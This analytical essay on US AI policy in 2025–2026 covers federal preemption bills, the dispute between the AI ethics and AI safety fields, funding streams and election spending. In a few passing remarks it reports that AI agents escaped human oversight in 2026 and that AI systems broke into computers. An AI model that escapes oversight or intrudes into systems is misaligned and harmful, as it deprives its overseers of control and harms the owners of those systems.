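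Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also criticised the preemption, while two technology trade associations supported the draft, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from some industry groups as well as from civil society and labour groups.

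### Did safety groups hold to the coalition?

ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI rejected the trade, and Bullock wanted Congress to narrow the preemption before passing anything. This put all three on the same side as the civil rights groups on the June draft, despite the audits. ARI went furthest, because it gave civil rights the most prominent place in its case and worked directly with the Leadership Conference. In 2025 the two groups had appeared together mainly on lists that Demand Progress organised.

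ARI also had a tactical reason to argue this way. In 2025, opponents of the moratorium won over Republicans by talking about children and musicians. The new draft needed Democratic votes, and Democrats are more likely to care about discrimination. ARI may have ordered its arguments with those votes in mind, even if it believed all of them.

Safety advocates disagreed more about what deal they would accept. Bullock predicted that an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community would support a one-to-one trade, or at least stay neutral. But eight safety groups appeared to take a tougher position by signing the letter of 16 September, with its demand that states remain free to go beyond any federal minimum. Under Bullock's version, states would have lost that freedom on frontier safety.

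Refusing the June draft was also an easier test of safety groups' loyalty to ethics groups than it looks, because they had selfish reasons to refuse. They would have lost SB 53, the RAISE Act and any stronger successors. Bullock named Colorado's law among those that would be lost, but he argued mainly from the loss of future safety laws and the political strength of child-safety groups. A bill that granted the audits, kept the states' frontier laws and abolished only their rules on bias would be a harder test, but the House sponsors did not propose one.

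The refusal also carried little risk. The sponsors had published the text for comment, and neither sponsor seemed to have the backing of party leaders, according to Bullock. An organisation can denounce a draft in June to get better terms in July. Its public statement does not show what its lobbyists would accept in private, or what it would do if the bill were one vote short of passing.

### The narrower bill of July

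Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. They had spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the preemption in response, according to Capitol Releases. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). The coalition therefore deserves some credit for the change, but nobody can say how much belongs to any one group, because Peters did not say which advocates had mattered.

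The new preemption came close to the one-to-one trade. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they handle that risk, and reports of safety incidents. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biased hiring model falls well outside that definition, so the bill would affect the three rules from the earlier example differently.

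| State rule on a hiring model | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Employers must compare results for men and women every year | Survives | Survives |
| Employers may use only models that developers tested before sale | Probably falls | Probably survives |
| Developers must test before sale and retrain if necessary | Falls | Probably survives |

One clause leaves some doubt about whether state bias tests for developers would survive. It expressly protects state civil rights rules for businesses that use AI, but only if those rules place no substantive obligations on how developers train, test or release models. A developer might argue from this that Congress meant to block state bias tests as well. The argument looks weak because the ban itself covers only the three areas, but the sponsors could have removed the doubt by listing civil rights rules for developers among the exceptions.

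The safety rules also became stronger in one respect, because the Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final, renewable one 90 days. A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day. The government could not restrict a model because of such a risk in any other way, which would prevent another improvised decision like the one on Fable 5. But only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need assessments of whether their plans were good enough. Other large developers would need only a yearly check that they were following their plans.

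After the revision, a safety group's support for the bill would not by itself show that it had deserted AI ethics. Accepting the June draft would have meant trading away other people's protections, but accepting the July bill would mostly mean giving up state laws that the safety field itself had fought for.

### The Senate talks

The Senate was working on its own bill, which Ted Cruz, the commerce committee's chairman, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz had championed the moratorium a year earlier, and his attempt to write a safety law was a sign that Republicans were taking catastrophic risk more seriously again.

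Senators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In exchange, as in the House, federal law would preempt state AI laws.

The talks gained and lost momentum within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By the next day, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns, and senators disagreed about how far the law should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). On 16 September, the day safety and consumer groups sent their letter to Senate leaders, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*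 (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut".

Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed on 29 September that the committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold. He said the committee could now consider a bill only in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. On the same day, Trump and the AI companies signed the White House accord. By December, six of the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors, so safety groups were getting a voluntary version of the audits without a new federal law against state rules.

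## What each side has said about the other since 2025

Organisations from AI ethics and AI safety could oppose the same bill without settling their old quarrel, which individual writers kept going. Critics in AI ethics accused safety advocates of helping technology companies and the armed forces. Some safety advocates complained that the public confused their work with attempts to police bias and speech, and that this confusion made them a target for Republicans. A few people looked for points everyone could agree on.

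### Did safety talk serve the industry?

The distraction argument of 2023 was mainly about attention and resources. In 2025 the AI Now Institute added the charge that interest in existential risk had "served to further cement government relationships with the tech industry". Its main evidence came from the British and American AI safety institutes. Companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic had set or helped set some of the institutes' testing standards, and most work done in the name of safety was voluntary.

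AI Now also doubted that the companies had ever meant what they said. Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months he was lobbying against what AI Now considered a minor safety provision.

This history is more damaging to the companies than to safety campaigners. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which the campaigners badly wanted, so the two groups cannot have had the same aims. AI Now has a stronger case about the testing agreements, which gave companies a say in how governments would judge them. Lobbying records would help settle the rest. The charge would look much stronger if the companies that warned most loudly about catastrophe had regularly backed the same rules as safety groups, and those rules had mainly hurt smaller rivals.

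In their book *The AI Con*, published in May 2025, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made the broader accusation that people who predict doom and people who promise abundance are alike, because both exaggerate what the machines can do. A safety researcher could agree that executives exaggerate and still want strict rules. The accusation is decisive only if the dangerous abilities are imaginary, a claim that became much harder to maintain after AI agents escaped human oversight in 2026.

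### "Safety revisionism" and the armed forces

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, both of AI Now, made a more technical case in April 2025. In traditional engineering, safety work starts from a risk threshold, the amount of risk a society or person is willing to accept. Airliner designers, for example, must show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, and the regulator decides how improbable it must be.

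In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI has no thresholds for tolerable risk, and that companies and "AI safety" organisations have used their own judgements instead, distorted by talk of an arms race and by speculation about extinction. Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for replacing established methods and vocabulary with vaguer ones. In their view, this helps the armed forces adopt general-purpose models that would not meet the standards for other defence systems.

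Red-teaming is an example of their concern. Testers may learn a lot about a model's weaknesses in two weeks of red-teaming, but they still can't tell a commander how often the model will misidentify a target.

Safety groups can reply that they want much the same remedy, since eight of them asked the Senate for binding government standards in September 2026. Anthropic, the company closest to the safety field, also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons. But this reply doesn't cover the years when almost all the available tests were voluntary. Procurement files would be the best evidence on that period. Khlaaf and Myers West are right if defence officials accepted a model because it had passed a laboratory's own evaluation, without asking for the failure rates they would have demanded from any other supplier. If officials asked for both, the new tests did no harm.

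### Gebru and the critics of autumn 2026

The argument intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. In a column in The Intercept that month, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) restated the distraction argument and complained that a choice between apocalypse and redemption left out data centres and military AI.

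Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, attacked the safety field's expertise. Greenwood imagined a country that ignored its aviation engineers and paid new graduates and eccentric bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and attack people with drones. The satire is about who gets funding and attention, which AI ethics researchers had complained about since 2023. It works less well as an argument about risk, because the threat from dogs is imaginary, while AI systems had already broken into computers.

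On 1 October, two days after President Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord, Timnit Gebru said, "What is actually happening is regulatory capture" (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gebru argued that Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation, so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws.

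Gebru's description fits the voluntary accord fairly well but the safety groups less well. When the Alliance for Secure AI and its partners sued AI companies in November, they too relied on an existing law, so they were close to Gebru on the remedy, though they disagreed with her about the danger.

In another interview that month, Gebru said that warnings of extinction carry a coded message that the machine will bring utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She criticized campaigners as well as executives for this, and cited the letters that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in 2015 and 2023 (transcript in Duran, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*).

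It is reasonable to accuse a company of wanting to control superintelligence if it says the technology is deadly and builds it anyway. The accusation is hard to make against FLI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence and kept the industry out of its New Orleans meeting. Gebru did not blame safety advocates for the government's attacks on fairness research. Her dispute with them began before the backlash and continued after it started.

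### The advice to leave old allies behind

Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the safety side's best-known response to the backlash, *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, on 17 February 2025, six days after Vance's speech in Paris. Leicht wrote that safety advocates had done well in 2023 because they were often the first people to explain AI to politicians such as Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. By 2025, Leicht wrote, politicians believed they understood AI, and their aides could find out in one search who had supported SB 1047.

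Leicht thought the field was in "the worst of both worlds" because Republicans associated it with Democrats and punished it for that, while Democrats did not care enough to defend it. He noted that few Democrats had objected to Vance's speech. He also warned advocates against "poisoned wins", including broad state AI bills and alliances with environmentalists against data centres or with established industries against job losses. He suggested they might even distance themselves from the kind of legislation people associated them with.

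The backlash had a traceable effect on Leicht's advice, which he gave in response to official hostility. Safety groups that followed it would have moved away from the laws and partners that AI ethics groups valued.

He did not blame AI ethics itself, but others did. *Preventing AI safety politicization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes AI ethics as "left-coded" and association with it as one of the most likely ways for safety to become a partisan issue. The post recommends that safety advocates neither join the ethics field nor appear to oppose it. *Making a conservative case for alignment* recommends presenting alignment research to Republicans as a matter of national security, "distinct from less serious attempts to just make AI woke".

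During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Max Winga, who campaigns on the risks of superintelligence, wrote that technical safety was suffering because of poor messaging and because so much effort had gone into "preventing AIs from saying bad words". Winga said this work had almost nothing to do with superintelligence.

### Was association with bias work to blame?

Senator Ted Cruz's complaint about "censorship" showed that people did confuse the two, and the confusion predated the backlash. In a discussion of another forum post, *Public-facing censorship is safety theater*, a commenter warned that researchers thought they were preventing extinction, while the public thought the researchers were automating partisan censorship. In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", a phrase that everybody supports but defines differently.

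But this does not mean that AI ethics researchers caused the trouble. Companies decided what their chatbots would refuse to say, and they had commercial reasons to avoid embarrassing answers. Most of the state laws that ethics groups defended in 2025 dealt with decisions about jobs, housing or policing, which have little to do with offensive language.

The Pentagon dispute also weakens the charge, although Winga cited it in support. He said defence officials mocked Anthropic as woke, but the company's refusals had nothing to do with racial bias or offensive speech. The officials therefore did not need fairness research as a pretext for the label.

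In September 2026 safety advocates faced another wave of attacks. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described social media accounts that accused people who warned about AI of promoting "left-wing or globalist agendas", and said industry insiders and political groups were amplifying them. *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* claimed that safety advocates were building "the infrastructure for automated censorship". Many safety groups had already courted conservatives and kept quiet about discrimination, but this had not protected them.

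An experiment could test the charge more directly. Researchers could show Republican voters or congressional staff the same proposal for audits of frontier models, and tell half of them that its sponsor also works on racial bias. If support were much lower in that half, the association would be damaging. If support were about the same in both halves, the opposition would seem to be about regulation.

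### The security framing in practice

Leicht thought that simply replacing "safety" with "security" would fail, because politicians would notice that "Paulus, head of AI security" wanted the same things as "Saulus, head of AI safety" and would ask what had changed. He thought advocates first had to decide which of their old policies to give up.

The argument for talking about security is that governments kept paying attention to it while they dropped fairness. When the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model became apparent in 2026, officials already had a testing centre and terms for discussing the problem.

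A reader who replied to Leicht wrote that safety concerns the harm we might do to others, while security concerns the question "What harm might be done to us?" The reader had unintentionally explained what the framing leaves out. Discrimination usually comes from a country's own employers, landlords and police and affects its residents, so an official who thinks only about foreign enemies and rogue machines has no reason to look for it.

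Some people in AI safety had doubts about the framing too. In his March 2025 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation", Leicht denied that AI was bound to become a national-security matter. A month later Khlaaf and Myers West used "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the subtitle of their own paper. Although they came from opposite sides of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, all three feared that treating a military race as inevitable would bring it about.

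It is also unclear how much the framing achieved. Congress and the White House took catastrophic risk more seriously after Mythos and the escapes of that summer gave them something concrete to worry about. Leicht had warned in 2025 against waiting for such events, because the first serious accident might be a catastrophe. He was right that waiting was a gamble, but safety advocates were lucky that the warnings came before any catastrophe.

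### Why conservatives joined

The conservatives who helped defeat the moratorium were not motivated mainly by security. Woolf interviewed several of them for Transformer in 2025, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the moratorium because it would have undone a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. Leicht had written, perhaps correctly, that Texas legislation was very unlikely to shape the arrival of superintelligence, but this law gave a Republican politician her own reason to oppose the federal government.

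Others had religious reasons. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that the question for many evangelicals was "man's place in the cosmos". Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's podcast, thought that building a mind greater than the human one was among the most blasphemous things a person could do. Steinhauser's colleague Peyton Hornberger divided the movement's worries into immediate harms and existential threats. Her examples of immediate harm were about children and mental health, not discrimination.

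Safety groups could therefore win conservative allies without talking about security, but the causes they shared still left little room for the ethics field's main concern. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further in his outreach to conservatives when he spoke at a National Conservatism conference in September 2025. He posted the text on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). Kaj Sotala, a regular contributor there, had expected to like the talk but found much of it "demonizing anyone associated with building AI". He worried that liberals who heard AI described as a threat to conservatives might decide to support it.

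### Safety advocates who rejected the advice

*The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed concern about polarisation and suggested ways to interest right-wing readers. The writer, a veteran of campaigns for economic equality and lower emissions, had "zero interest in pretending to be conservative" and didn't think conservatives should have to pretend to be leftists. The writer wanted each group to work honestly on what it believed and to support the others without coordinating with them.

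Leicht's essay prompted a LessWrong discussion titled *AI safety policy won't go on like this*. One commenter accepted that preventing AI from killing everyone was an unfashionable message, but wrote that "it's still the thing I care about".

Gabriel Alfour, who designed a lobbying campaign for the safety group ControlAI, had a more practical objection. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argued that most politicians and ordinary people had never heard of the risk of extinction, so advocates who worried about seeming respectable were solving the wrong problem and should simply tell people about the risk.

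The evidence on whether warnings of extinction win support is mixed. ControlAI's team of three persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back safety measures publicly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The same post cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, even though advocates were talking about extinction more often. The survey cannot show that the message caused the fall, but it suggests that an argument that persuades a legislator in a private meeting may not persuade the public.

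All these people refused to disguise their beliefs. None of them said they did so out of loyalty to AI ethics, so their refusal did not by itself bring the fields closer.

### Attempts at common ground

Calls for an alliance also predate the backlash. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people worried about extinction and people worried about other harms needed broadly the same actions, and could work together while disagreeing about nearly everything else. It listed four earlier attempts by academics to connect near-term and long-term concerns.

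The most careful joint text since 2025 is a list of points of agreement that members of two groups of forecasters published in Asterisk magazine in November 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues had written "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass humans. In "AI as Normal Technology", which was in effect a reply, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and expected its effects to take decades.

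They agreed that AI would behave like an ordinary technology only until somebody built a system that could match people at nearly everything, but they still disagreed about how soon that might happen. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems, and they supported transparency, audits and more expertise in government.

This is critical bridging, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term. Narayanan has also done well-known research on fairness, which gives the text some connection to AI ethics. But the two groups had argued over forecasts, so they did not have to settle whether a regulator should spend additional money on biased hiring software or on models that escape human control.

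Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI hype, gave Coxon limited support when conservatives attacked Coxon in September 2026. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) began by defending Coxon against false claims about his career, and Marcus valued Coxon's account of what people inside the companies were thinking. But Marcus also wrote that talk of human extinction by 2030 was absurd and had made real harms worse. Being attacked by the same people led him to defend an opponent, though it did not change his mind about extinction.

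### How outsiders describe the factions

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) grouped people by whether they worried about far-future risks, present problems, profits or national security. Two guides from 2026 add more groups but still treat AI ethics and AI safety as separate.

In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, published by NPR on 26 September, McQue (2026) rejected the idea of two opposing sides and described a range of competing ideologies. The illustration includes Gebru, Amodei, Bannon, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. NPR named the whole debate after one faction, AI safety, which Gebru has spent years criticising.

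Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute, a nonprofit that works on technology and politics, identifies six factions in *The AI factions* (2026): the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. In the September version, *AI Factions*, she also explains how four of them understand the word "safety".

| Camp | What "safety" means |
|---|---|
| AI Safety | Preventing extinction |
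| AI Ethics | Preventing bias and discrimination |
| MAGA | Protecting children |
| Tech Right | Regulatory capture in disguise |

The list helps explain how so many groups could campaign for "AI safety" in 2025 and 2026 while wanting different laws. It also shows that Gebru and the Tech Right both make the accusation of regulatory capture, although she wants companies held to the law and the Tech Right wants less regulation.

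The ethics field has precedent for using the word "safety" to cover its own concerns. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, pointed out that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination under the heading of safe and effective systems. Wang traced this usage to conventional safety science, the tradition that Khlaaf and Myers West wanted to restore.

Gage wrote that the two fields "compete for regulatory oxygen" and that the fight over TESCREAL had left "open wounds". Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym for seven movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, which they accuse of continuing the eugenics tradition. People in AI safety who belong to those movements take the accusation personally.

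Gage distinguishes the AI Populists by their question, "who has power?", which AI ethics researchers had already asked for years. She expects many more progressive groups to join the populists, so campaigners may take up one of the ethics field's oldest concerns without joining the field.

### Prominent voices and whole communities

Gebru, Bender and Leicht don't speak for their fields, though they are easy to quote. Gebru's institute, DAIR, signed letters alongside the safety group Encode in 2025, but she was still criticising FLI in interviews a year later. Forum posts are even less representative, because anyone with an account can write one.

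The best evidence about a wider group comes from *Artificial Intelligence, the Consolidation of Power, and (Resisting) the Political Order*, by Salzano, Johnston and colleagues. Between August and November 2025, the team collected the "About us" pages of 53 nonprofits working for ethical, just or democratic AI, including AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society. At least two researchers read the material on each nonprofit. The team sorted the nonprofits by whether they saw AI's problems as technical, as a matter for government, or as social, and found that nearly all of the nonprofits cared about who makes decisions about AI and how.

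Salzano and colleagues contrasted this with TESCREAL thinking, which they believe holds that the end justifies the means. They had set out to find an opposite to TESCREAL, so the contrast does not show that the 53 organisations define themselves against AI safety. The passages Salzano and colleagues quote are about Black and Indigenous communities, surveillance, immigration enforcement and education. Some of the organisations want AI development to stop, a demand more often associated with the safety field.

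Salzano and colleagues recommended that the 53 organisations build broader coalitions around their shared concern for process. They meant coalitions among these organisations, and did not suggest inviting safety groups.

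## Money: grants, new funds and election spending

Donors promised both fields more money after January 2025, but the two fields still got their money mainly from different sources. A few donors supported groups in both. The clearest example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was already doing so before the backlash.

### The growth of safety funding

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new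 organisation for alignment research.

Funding from other safety donors was growing too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed $60 million in 2025 and will direct $350 million in 2026. The bulletin also forecasts another $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

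Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for spending faster. It thought AI might transform the world within a few years, and it wanted safety organisations to be ready for a wave of new donations. It did not mention the Trump administration's hostility to either field.

Safety money had caused resentment well before this. In 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* revealed that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, "potentially boxing out other worries". This was a version of the distraction argument, with safety-funded staff drawing attention away from other concerns. The later growth in safety funding is weaker evidence for that argument, because Moskovitz and Tuna seem to have added money rather than moved it from work on discrimination. But congressional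 offices have limited time, and a field that can pay for fellows is likely to get more of it.

### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative to give the public more say over AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the members as the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment.

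The member foundations chose five subjects: democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Under security they included automated decisions about credit and lending, which AI ethics researchers have studied for years. The government also favoured the word "security", but it had dropped its concern about such decisions.

John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to "defer decisions to a handful of companies". Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* gives a similar reason, that the communities most affected by AI should have the greatest say in it. The foundations presented the launch as a response to the industry, though it came three months after Trump's order on "woke AI" and could have been a response to the backlash.

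Humanity AI mostly brought together donors that were already funding AI ethics. Seven of its ten members had supported Data & Society in 2022 or 2023, according to that group's *Funder List*. Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar were also funding the AI Now Institute by June 2024, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks nonprofits.

The initiative's members make their own "aligned" grants and contribute to a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. In February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in aligned grants, including $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and AI. AI Now, an ethics institute, was thus getting money to work on the safety field's most successful subject, though it had approached that subject as a critic of military AI.

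The pooled fund made its first grants in May 2026, totalling $8 million. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, ten organisations received $500,000 each, including AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), TechEquity and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Data & Society received $3 million to lead AI Civics, which will begin with discussions in libraries about how communities can direct the use of AI. In Data & Society's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its director, Janet Haven, says the institute will use AI Civics to deepen its work on accountability in 2026.

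None of the organisations Ford named was an AI safety group. The closest were the Council on Foreign Relations, which would study AI issues facing the United States and the world, and the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with academics and campaigners. The fund promised another $10 million through an open call, which safety groups could in principle apply for.

Humanity AI is small compared with the safety funders. Its $500 million comes to $100 million a year, and Coefficient Giving committed more than three times that in one month. Humanity AI's money also has to cover art and schools as well as discrimination and labour. Some of it may be money the members would have spent anyway, since they choose their own aligned grants.

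### Donors with grantees in both fields

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which works closely with the safety field, names both Coefficient Giving and the Omidyar Network as supporters. Omidyar also supports ethics institutes, and had been funding Data & Society since at least 2022. ARI was founded only in late 2023, so Omidyar cannot have funded both ARI and Data & Society for very long before the backlash.

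The largest known grant to ARI came before the backlash. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*, already online in December 2024, records $3 million over two years. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as work on risks from advanced AI, but ARI could spend general support as it liked. ARI may have used some of the money to study state laws against discrimination in hiring. If so, a safety donor helped defend the ethics field's laws without changing its own priorities.

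Encode has a similar mix of donors. It lists two safety funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), alongside general charities such as the Heising-Simons Foundation and Prince Harry and Meghan's Archewell Foundation. FLI announced $250,000 for the group on 1 February 2025, according to FLI's *Encode* (2025). Vance spoke in Paris ten days later, so his speech cannot have prompted the funding.

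The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers the best test of whether a safety donor changed its attitude to fairness. It makes grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped create Skype. Outside advisers estimate how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar, and Tallinn decides how much to rely on each adviser. In the second half of 2024, the fund set up a separate Fairness Track with three advisers. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) allow a comparison of the rounds before and after the backlash began.

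| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All recommended grants | $19.01 million | $34.33 million |
| Recommended by Fairness Track advisers | $2.26 million (12%) | $1.8 million (5%) |
| Their largest recommendation | AI Objectives Institute, $419,000 | Centre for the Governance of AI, $318,000 |
| Total for Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |

The fairness advisers' share fell by more than half while the fund's total nearly doubled. In 2025 they recommended $170,000 each for FAR.AI, a safety research group, and Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell. Their largest recommendation went to an institute usually counted in the safety field. Almost all of Encode's tenfold increase came from Freedom Track advisers, and none came from Fairness Track advisers.

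The fund warned that its advisers had often crossed between tracks in 2025, and it also sorted the grants by what applicants said they were working on. Fairness did much better on this count, with applicants who marked their work as relevant to it receiving $14.3 million, or 42 per cent. That figure probably overstates the support for fairness, because ticking a box took little effort and most of these applicants had also marked their work as relevant to freedom. The fund seems to have been interested in fairness before the backlash and to have kept that interest afterwards, without clearly increasing it.

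Two of the 2025 fairness advisers were Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, who proposed the four modes of engagement between the fields. Their advice put critical bridging into practice with a safety donor's money. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also funded a connection between the fields in 2025 by giving general support to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to its *2025 Grants*. The same list includes a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage and child well-being, so FLI was also building ties with conservatives.

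The OpenAI Foundation, which was expected to fund safety work, also supports community organisations. It awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them in December 2025, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, and promised $50 million more for 2026. Some of these organisations may work with people whom AI has harmed. But the AI Now Institute has refused corporate money since mid-2022, and researchers who investigate OpenAI would have good reason to avoid a foundation that owns part of it.

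### What grant records leave out

Grant start dates can mislead anyone looking for an effect of the backlash. The Ford Foundation approved a grant to Data & Society in November 2024, before Trump's inauguration, but the grant period ran from June 2025 to May 2026. Sorting grants by start date would make this one look like a reaction to his policies. Ford's database also lists the amount as $0, which is almost certainly wrong for a year of general support.

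Money often reaches an organisation through another one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid Encode through the March On Foundation in 2024, and AI Now receives its money through Aspiration, a fiscal sponsor that handles finances for other nonprofits. In a pooled fund like Humanity AI's, nobody can trace one foundation's money to a particular grantee.

Grants for general support can hide the start of a new group such as Humans First, a spin-off of the Center for AI Safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.1 million for the centre in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025, all as general support. The fund's records don't show whether the centre used any of this money to develop Humans First.

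The Secure AI Project, a safety group, does not disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of them, and its own list shows a $383,000 recommendation in 2025. Data & Society also had an anonymous donor in 2022. An anonymous donor could be supporting both fields, so they may share more funding than the public record shows.

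### The 2026 elections

The industry entered electoral politics first. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million network to support candidates friendly to the industry, according to Fortune (2025). Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. The network's spokesman portrayed Bores as a tool of effective altruism (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

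AI-focused political committees had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November, according to Gage. Industry committees spent $27.9 million of this, and safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million. Gage found no political spending by the AI ethics field.

The industry had more money in reserve than these figures show. By September, Meta's network had raised over $110 million and Leading the Future about $76 million. The other side also depended heavily on money from people and companies in the AI industry. In Gage's September count, money from outside the industry made up less than 2 per cent of the total.

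Much of the safety side's money went through Public First Action, whose affiliated committees supported candidates in both parties. Anthropic gave it $40 million. Early in the campaign, Anthropic had given only $20 million and did not allow that money to be used to influence federal elections. At least $5.5 million that Public First Action passed to its committees therefore came from other donors, whom it refused to name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

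Heavy spending did not guarantee success. Safety committees spent $21.3 million to help Bores in a Democratic primary for Congress, against $8.2 million from an industry committee, and he lost by 39 to 35 per cent. In November, the Democrats whom Public First supported won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, but most of the Republicans it supported lost. The ten candidates whom the populist committees Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election also lost. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the committees deserve only limited credit.

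### What unequal money may do to the alliance

American charities may not support or oppose candidates, and most research institutes in both fields are charities. The safety field found donors for separate political committees, but the ethics field did not. As a result, a legislator who writes a law on frontier models can hope for millions of dollars in support from safety committees, while one who writes a law on biased hiring software can expect nothing comparable from the ethics field. Legislators may therefore give hiring bias less time when the two subjects compete for a place in the same bill.

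The source of the money is another obstacle. AI Now and Timnit Gebru accuse AI companies of shaping the rules meant to restrain them, and a safety network that relies on Anthropic's money is an obvious example. ARI takes no money from companies, but its president, Brad Carson, also helps lead Public First Action. An ethics group that worked with ARI would have to explain why it trusted the two organizations to stay separate.

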